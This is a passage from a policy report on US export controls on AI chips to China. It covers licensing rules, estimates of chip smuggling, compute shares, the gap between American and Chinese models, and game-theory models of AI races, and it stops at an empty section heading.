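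CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the result as three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could import none. Nearly every other country, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, faced a national cap of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, or about 790 million TPP. A cap in TPP covers fewer chips as the chips improve, and CSIS calculated that the same allowance would cover about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of the later GB300s.

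CSIS read the caps as an admission that BIS could not police every shipment. With fewer spare chips worldwide, fewer would reach China. A company from a middle-tier country could get much more, up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, if it met strict security requirements and reduced its dependence on Chinese suppliers.

Like Belfield's proposed treaty, this made countries' access to chips conditional. Belfield's treaty would require certified safety rules, whereas these conditions protected chips and model weights from theft and diversion and did not require a country to regulate dangerous models.

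Companies had 120 days to comply, according to BIS. In May 2025, the month that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster reports that the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. CSIS had warned that middle-tier countries would resent being deliberately kept a generation behind, and it expected some to build their own systems or turn to published Chinese models, which the control on weights did not cover.

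Even friendly governments disliked depending on Washington's permission, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to use chips as the reward in a safety treaty. But Washington wrote the framework without negotiating it, and countries might accept similar limits more readily in a treaty that they helped write and that also bound the United States.

### Chips for a fee

While the Trump administration was abandoning the worldwide licence, it also changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, citing the risk that Chinese supercomputers would use it. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Officials now argued that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

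On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would also allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had applied a presumption of denial, meaning they refused an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. They now decide case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is just within these limits, and the B200 far exceeds them.

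The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. The application must also list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

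The new US review policy for exports of advanced AI chips to China came with higher US tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go on to China. This lets the government collect the 25 per cent tariff at the border.

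Oddly, an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in China gets case-by-case review, while the same chip for that company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

The H200 decision partly supports the argument that chip controls give the United States bargaining power. It shows that Washington will lift a control in exchange for something, as any bargain over safety would require. But Washington asked for money, priority for American customers and protection against misuse of the chips by barred parties. None of the conditions in BIS's explanation concerns how a Chinese developer tests its models. BIS justified the policy by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and China is unlikely to share that aim.

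Washington has less left to offer for safety commitments now that it has sold the H200 for a fee. It still withholds newer chips, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect to get those for money too. Chinese officials also saw American policy on the H20 change direction twice in four months, so they have some reason to doubt that a promise of chips would last as long as the safety measures they would give in return.

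The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects to the sales on other grounds, warning that they will help China develop better frontier models and that the conditions are hard to enforce. It calls cloud access the easiest remaining way around the controls.

### The rule of November 2026

In January 2009, BIS advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company even though shipping those chips to China required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

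BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments and considers changes. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

The rule controls the movement and use of the chips and does not redefine renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Significant means an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000 across all the chips involved. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller gains no protection by choosing not to ask.

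Several provisions make the 12 million TPP threshold harder to evade. Morrison Foerster explains that the count covers "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across connected buildings. The duty also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese customers long after its chips were first bought, even if someone else bought them. US export law normally ignores a small share of US content in a foreign-made product, but that exception does not apply here.

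Officials will review applications for chip rentals case by case, while a Chinese company that wants to buy chips for its own data centre abroad faces a presumption of denial. This makes renting easier than owning, but BIS has yet to make the decisions that will determine how much easier.

Data centres that already provided more than the permitted amount when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable", so the treatment of existing services may end up in court.

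BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that shops and social media companies show their users. It reasoned that these do not pose the same security threat. Only chips used exclusively for this purpose qualify, and operators must report on them, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, which CSIS expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The same chips can also train a language model, so an inspector who only counts them cannot tell how they are being used.

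A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. BIS may have made the exemption because it finds American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also serves the commercial aim of having other countries rely on American suppliers.

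The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and these designers now have fewer ways to show otherwise. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or penalties on their companies.

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Framework eighteen months after the agency stopped defending it. The repeal removes the export classification for model weights but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

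The dangers BIS names are better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The United States and China share some of these risks, but the rule treats them as things a rival state might do with American chips, and its remedy is to keep the chips away from that state. China's Commerce Ministry responded within a day by warning of unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes.

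### What 12 million TPP can do

The line is much lower than it sounds. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 before rounding:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

About 333 B200 chips are enough to reach the threshold, while the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for clusters was about 100,000 H100s.

To find out how long a training run would take at the line, divide the TPP by the bit length. At 16-bit precision, chips with a combined TPP of 12 million can perform 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. If they reach 40 per cent of that speed:

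0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second
10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

A company that stayed at the limit would need more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and over ten years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. With 8-bit arithmetic and the same share of peak speed, it would need about half as long, which is still too slow to compete at the frontier.

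A company could still do a lot with 758 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million H800 hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so 758 chips could train a model close to the best American ones of December 2024 in about 3,700 hours, or five months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it did up to 2023, the same number of chips could match that model in less than three weeks by December 2026.

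The limit also applies to computing power in use at one time, whereas a training-compute threshold applies to the total used. A customer may therefore rent 750 chips for as long as it likes, and could perhaps rent 750 from each of several unconnected operators. Those separate clusters would be of little use for a single large training run, but nearly as good as one big cluster for running finished models or many small experiments. BIS therefore has more control over the size of a Chinese company's projects abroad than over their number.

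Even a low threshold leaves room for joint safety research, because many experiments on how to test models or interpret their internal workings use tens of chips, sometimes only one. Unless some other restriction applied, a Chinese company could take part in such work through a foreign data centre without coming near 12 million TPP. Research that involves retraining the largest models, or testing systems of AI agents at large scale, could exceed that threshold.

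### How a cloud provider checks its customers

The rule depends on data centres knowing whom they serve. "Know your customer" checks began in banking, where they help to detect money laundering. In cloud computing, the provider verifies who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, checks the names against government blacklists, asks what the computing is for, and watches for orders that don't fit the stated purpose. For example, a new company with no website that wants a thousand chips for six months should attract attention. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal.

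The 2026 rules added checks of this kind to the export system. The January rule requires a Chinese buyer of H200s to screen their remote users. The November rule directs data centres, foreign foundries and exporters to look for direct and indirect ownership by companies or people in the restricted countries.

A customer's ownership is often difficult to establish. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on an American blacklist, rented Nvidia A100s through third parties before October 2023. In such a case, the data centre's direct customer can be a genuine local company with nothing suspicious in its records. Providers also lose revenue when they turn customers away, so they have little commercial reason to investigate further than the law requires.

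A provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have carried out. It usually cannot see what the customer is computing, and most customers would not accept it if it could. A safety regulator would want much the same information about every large customer, whatever its nationality. The November rule requires providers to collect it about companies from a list of countries, for the benefit of one government. The same records could one day help two governments verify a limit on training, but each would first have to trust the other's providers to report honestly.

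### The bills before Congress

BIS issued these rules under its existing powers, and a later administration could withdraw them as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Framework. Four bills before Congress would make parts of the system more permanent.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet or through cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden, and the bill needs Senate approval and the president's signature to become law (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Wise (2026) advises cloud companies to prepare for customer verification and records of individual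 transactions (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

The November rule achieves only some of this without Congress. It applies when chips are exported, and when they are transferred or put to a different use abroad. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a chip in an American data centre, because a chip that has never left the United States has not been exported. The bill would cover that case. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis if a court found that the agency had exceeded its authority over exports.

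The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress the power to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, a few weeks after the president's announcement on the H200. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, and would have the United States act alone if they did not.

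Of these texts, the AI Overwatch Act may matter most for negotiations with China. If a president offered chips in exchange for verified limits on training, Congress could block the sale. Beijing would value a concession more if it survived this review, because the next president would find it harder to reverse. But such a concession would also be much harder to obtain. American arms-control treaties have long had the same problem because they need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

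### China's own instruments

China has responded partly by discouraging its companies from buying chips that the United States allows them to buy. In July 2025, within weeks of the US decision to allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Regulators then pressed Chinese technology companies to stop buying the products Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, and the government told data centres with state funding to use domestic chips. In early 2026 it held up imports of the H200, then approved some purchases with conditions.

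In its complaint about the H20, the Cyberspace Administration cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of access or control. The accusation suited the Chinese government's aim of promoting domestic chips, but a bill like the Chip Security Act makes it easier to believe. This complicates efforts to use location checks in a future agreement, because many Chinese officials will have first encountered the idea as an American tool of enforcement against China.

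The discouragement also affects the argument about bargaining power, which depends on China wanting American chips. Beijing seems to want only a limited number, and only until its own manufacturers can replace them. The conditional approvals suggest that it is still short of chips. But if the policy succeeds, the United States will have less to offer each year.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. The Commerce Ministry said that preventing misuse was one of the aims and that most AI technology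 would remain freely exportable.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports 40 additions to the registration list across AI, biotechnology and solar power.

The two systems are almost opposites on remote access. The United States now controls the computing power that foreigners rent, while China would control the technology that leaves the country but let foreigners keep using its models over the internet. They differ because American companies hold the best chips, while Chinese companies want foreign customers for models that they run themselves or publish.

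Either the American or the Chinese government could now obstruct a joint test of an unpublished model. If researchers wanted to test in an American laboratory whether a new Chinese model could help make biological weapons, the developer might need a Chinese licence to send the weights, though it could probably let the Americans question the model over the internet. The repeal of the Diffusion Framework removed the American licence requirement written specifically for weights, but an American company would be unlikely to send something so valuable to China without asking the US government first. Remote testing is easier under both countries' rules, but scientists learn less from it because they see only the model's answers, not its inner workings.

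## Measurements of what the export controls have achieved

Whether the American controls have held Chinese developers back depends on how many barred chips still reach China, how much of the world's compute China holds, what its own factories can make and how far its models trail American ones. Analysts have estimated all four. The estimate of smuggled chips is the least certain, and it affects the estimate of China's compute.

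### Chips that reach China anyway

Smuggled chips can't be counted directly, so analysts estimate the total from known cases. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) expected that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. That was probably too low. CNAS (2025) modelled smuggling in 2024 and produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent.

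Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, and that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. BIS ended legal sales of the H800 in October 2023, so smuggling seems to have grown as the legal supply shrank.

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates the same flow twice, once from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and once from chips sold to buyers in China.

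On the supply side, Epoch added up the quantities given in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that investigators have found. For example, if 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Epoch's range of detection rates is about that wide. Its median of 25 per cent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nothing closer was available. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

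At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, which gives an estimate of 700,000 chips. Reporters have found dozens of sellers, but each could sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table compares it with the CNAS estimate and with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. All figures are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

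| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
| Zakaria | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates don't independently confirm one another, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used part of the CNAS model of the Chinese market. Epoch's interval is also too narrow. Averaging two estimates cancels out their errors only if the errors are independent, and several of the same cases appear at both ends of Epoch's calculation.

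Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in Epoch's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may have held no controlled chips, and customs statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Still, the gap is about as large as expected if the lower estimates were right and much of the smuggling went through Malaysia.

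### Megaspeed, and Nvidia's changed account

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, accounts for a large part of the alleged total. It became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, three weeks after the United States extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

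AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes Megaspeed's internal contract approvals for 2024 and 2025, which Reuters obtained. The approvals cover US$13.3 billion of contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware. One entry is a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems in a deal with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The documents do not show that any hardware reached China, or who used it. At the time, Chinese companies could often legally rent chips abroad.

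Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as allegedly diverted. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The US government had blacklisted Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary a few days earlier. Megaspeed and Alibaba both deny breaking American rules.

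On 8 December federal prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, but not Megaspeed, with conspiring to divert servers to China, some of them ordered on Megaspeed's behalf. The indictment ties Megaspeed to an existing case over $2.5 billion of servers made by the American firm Super Micro, according to AsiaOne's *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). If some of the Super Micro servers were Megaspeed's, Epoch's estimates count them twice, because Epoch treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases. Together the two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of Epoch's list.

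Nvidia's account of chip diversion has changed. On 17 May 2025 (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025)), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He argued that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, and Fortune quoted him as saying that one system weighed nearly two tons. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)).

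On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He conceded this in general terms, but maintained in his written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

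Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to play down smuggling, so the admission is good evidence that it happens, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled. McGuire considers that the most important open question, and he notes that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips went to Megaspeed without getting an answer.

### Who holds the world's compute

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and production data. Its separate work on smuggling implies a similar share for China. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled are 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's, then China holds about 9 per cent.

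These figures count chips by location rather than by user, so chips that Alibaba rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. The data for China are also poor. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's records of large computing clusters and warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Other statistics can overstate the American share. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, American firms account for 96 per cent of global compute capacity, but that figure attributes chips to the companies that designed them, so an Nvidia processor in Shanghai counts as American.

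It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the controls. American companies have more money than Chinese companies, so they would have bought more chips even without the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, also according to Epoch AI, so China has to add compute at that pace to keep its share.

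### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar result using assumptions chosen to favour Huawei. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

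SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic about Chinese factories. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend line of AI processors. A die is the bare piece of silicon that does the calculating. Each die also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China's shortage of it helps reconcile the two views. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI.

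In China, Huawei has taken much of Nvidia's place. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90 per cent of the country's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that by early 2026 Huawei had become the leading source of new computing power there, at least by rated speed. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)).

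That is revenue growth of 60 per cent in a year when the world's supply of new AI compute grew about 150 per cent. Revenue understates the growth in computing power, because each dollar buys more computing power every year. Even so, Huawei appears to be winning most of its home market while falling further behind its main rival.

### The gap between the best models

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that sacrificing safety rules for a lead that disappears within months makes no sense. The figures don't quite support that, because a percentage gap depends on the test. When both models score close to the maximum, the gap shrinks, however much they differ on harder problems.

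Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. In early 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any that laboratories in either country have kept private.

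Seven months is a short lead for a country with about seven times as much compute. A rough calculation shows why. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight, the two together are worth a doubling every 3.4 months:

1 ÷ (1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 3.4 months
log₂(7.2) ≈ 2.85 doublings
2.85 × 3.4 ≈ 10 months

A country with one-seventh of the compute and equally good algorithms should therefore trail by about ten months. The real gap may be shorter because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, concentrate their compute on a few large runs, or learn from American models. The calculation also assumes that each country puts the same fraction of its compute into its largest run, so it is too rough for a difference of three months to mean much. Still, it suggests that even a severe chip shortage holds a rival back by months rather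 than years as long as the whole field is moving this fast. The usefulness of such a lead in negotiating an agreement depends on assumptions that formal models make explicit.

### Two readings of the same numbers

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the controls are sound but that Washington has enforced them badly. He describes a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and objects to leaving enforcement to private companies. On this reading, smuggling shows how badly Chinese developers need American chips. Huawei's output supports him, since China plainly cannot replace the chips the controls withhold. An admission in China's state-run Global Times also supports him. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes a telecoms analyst who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to persist "for quite some time",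 partly because large training clusters cost so much.

Critics think the controls lead China to do without American hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a "failure" in May 2025 and said Chinese researchers would turn to Chinese chips (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025)). He was not a neutral judge, since by his own account Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent (Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025)).

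*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes a more careful version of the argument. It examines Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent published with its training code in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the model was trained on H20s, chips that American companies could sell to China without a licence at the time. On several standard tests, it did as well as leading open models of the day, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The paper credits techniques such as activating only part of the model for each token and calculating with lower-precision numbers. It concludes that better software erodes any control based on a chip's speed.

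Tencent reports that its model uses 52 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 7 trillion tokens, so the run took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent of rated speed, 10,000 H100s would need about six days for this, and 10,000 of the weaker H20s about 43. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, but its rated arithmetic speed is only about 15 per cent of the H100's. The control made the run take nearly seven times as much chip time but did not prevent it. That is an inconvenience for a single model of this size, but it could be a serious handicap for a company that wants to train dozens of experimental models before choosing one.

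It is also unclear whether the chip shortage produced the clever software. Gupta and colleagues point out that American university laboratories, which are also short of chips, use many of the same tricks, and large American companies have adopted them too because they save money.

The two readings are compatible, because controls could hold China back until 2030 and still leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards than it would have built without them. The effect also depends on the type of control. Blocking Nvidia's sales sends customers to Huawei, while blocking memory and chipmaking machines keeps Huawei from supplying them.

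Better data could settle some of this. If scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient, they should need less compute than American ones to reach the same score, and the difference should have grown since October 2022. Testing this would require reliable figures for both groups' training compute, including rented chips. If the controls speed up substitution, orders for Huawei's chips should jump after each new restriction by more than general demand growth would explain. The sudden ban on the H20 in April 2025 can't settle this, because Beijing began discouraging purchases of the chip within weeks of the ban's end in July, and nobody can tell which government's policy changed the orders.

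Every estimate of what the export controls have achieved includes a guess about what would have happened without them. Researchers cannot observe China without controls, and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. The United States restricted chips and chipmaking equipment in the same package, so their effects are hard to separate. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before each round of controls, and the Chinese government had been subsidising its chipmakers for years before 2022. American Action Forum guesses, fairly cautiously, that the controls slow China rather than stop it, and the measurements fit that reasonably well.

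### What hardware controls do not reach

Distillation also makes the gap between models a poor measure of the chip controls. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). A company can buy the answers it needs for distillation by the token from an ordinary account, unless the provider detects this and blocks it.

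Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, the chip controls may have worked better than the gap suggests, because Chinese companies used distillation to make up part of the difference.

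Controls on hardware alone would then leave distillation open as a cheaper route. To close it, companies that sell access to models would need to check their customers as cloud providers do. But a company that learns mainly from a rival's outputs has to wait for the rival to release a model, and it still needs chips to serve its own customers. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. If both happen at once, it will be hard to tell which one widened the gap.

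### Do scarce chips change safety work?

None of these measurements directly concerns safety. A shortage of chips could lead a Chinese developer to test its models less, since testing uses chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. There is very little evidence on this. Chinese developers do not publish how much compute they spend on safety testing, so nobody can compare the amounts before and after a new restriction.

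Arithmetic suggests that chips are not the main obstacle to basic tests. Suppose a developer puts 100,000 dangerous requests to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and lets it write 10,000 tokens in reply to each:

10^5 × 10^4 × 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/45,000 of what it took to train the model. A developer that skips such tests is more likely to lack time, staff or interest than compute. More ambitious work, such as retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive or running large groups of AI agents for weeks, takes far more compute. If the controls crowd out any safety research in China, it is probably this kind.

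A shortage of chips might also affect whether developers publish their models' weights. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can still win users by letting them run the model on their own machines. Tao reports that DeepSeek has released the weights of V4-Pro and that open-source software already supports the model on several Huawei systems, so publication also helps build a market for Chinese chips. If the controls encourage publication, they create a safety risk, because a developer cannot take published weights back.

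But Meta had plenty of chips when it published the weights of Llama 3.1, and a company may publish weights to attract engineers or to undercut a competitor's prices. A proper test of whether a chip shortage leads developers to publish their weights would compare Chinese developers that have more chips with those that have fewer, or the same developers before and after the H20 ban. Nobody appears to have run such a test.

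## What formal models predict about chip controls and agreements

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months, and the US government uses chip controls to preserve or widen that gap. Modellers can use game theory to work out whether such a gap makes an agreement easier. They specify each player's options and how much each player values every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would want to change only their own. The conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, so those assumptions deserve most of the scrutiny.

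### Closeness, information and risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and that of its rival, which takes no precautions, is 0.7. The leader wins only if it keeps its safety level below 0.1, so the chance of disaster is over 90 per cent. Against a rival at 0.2, the leader could win with a safety level of almost 0.6, so close races are more dangerous. Less obviously, the model also predicts that among bitter rivals, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

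Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace that second result to the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees winning. In their model, a lead only improves the odds, and they vary by how much. States that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they find they are close. Unless small leads are highly decisive, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. This is a modest argument for reporting duties and chip tracking, which would give rivals a better idea of each other's capabilities.

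In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), however, a wider gap can make disaster more likely if the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is capable. Such a laggard may use a risky technology while it is still behind, before it has learned to limit the risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it has caught up.

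A chip control can widen the gap between the leader and the laggard while also deepening the hostility between them. The wider gap makes the race safer, but the added hostility may lead a cautious laggard to take big risks.

### An agreement with a clock

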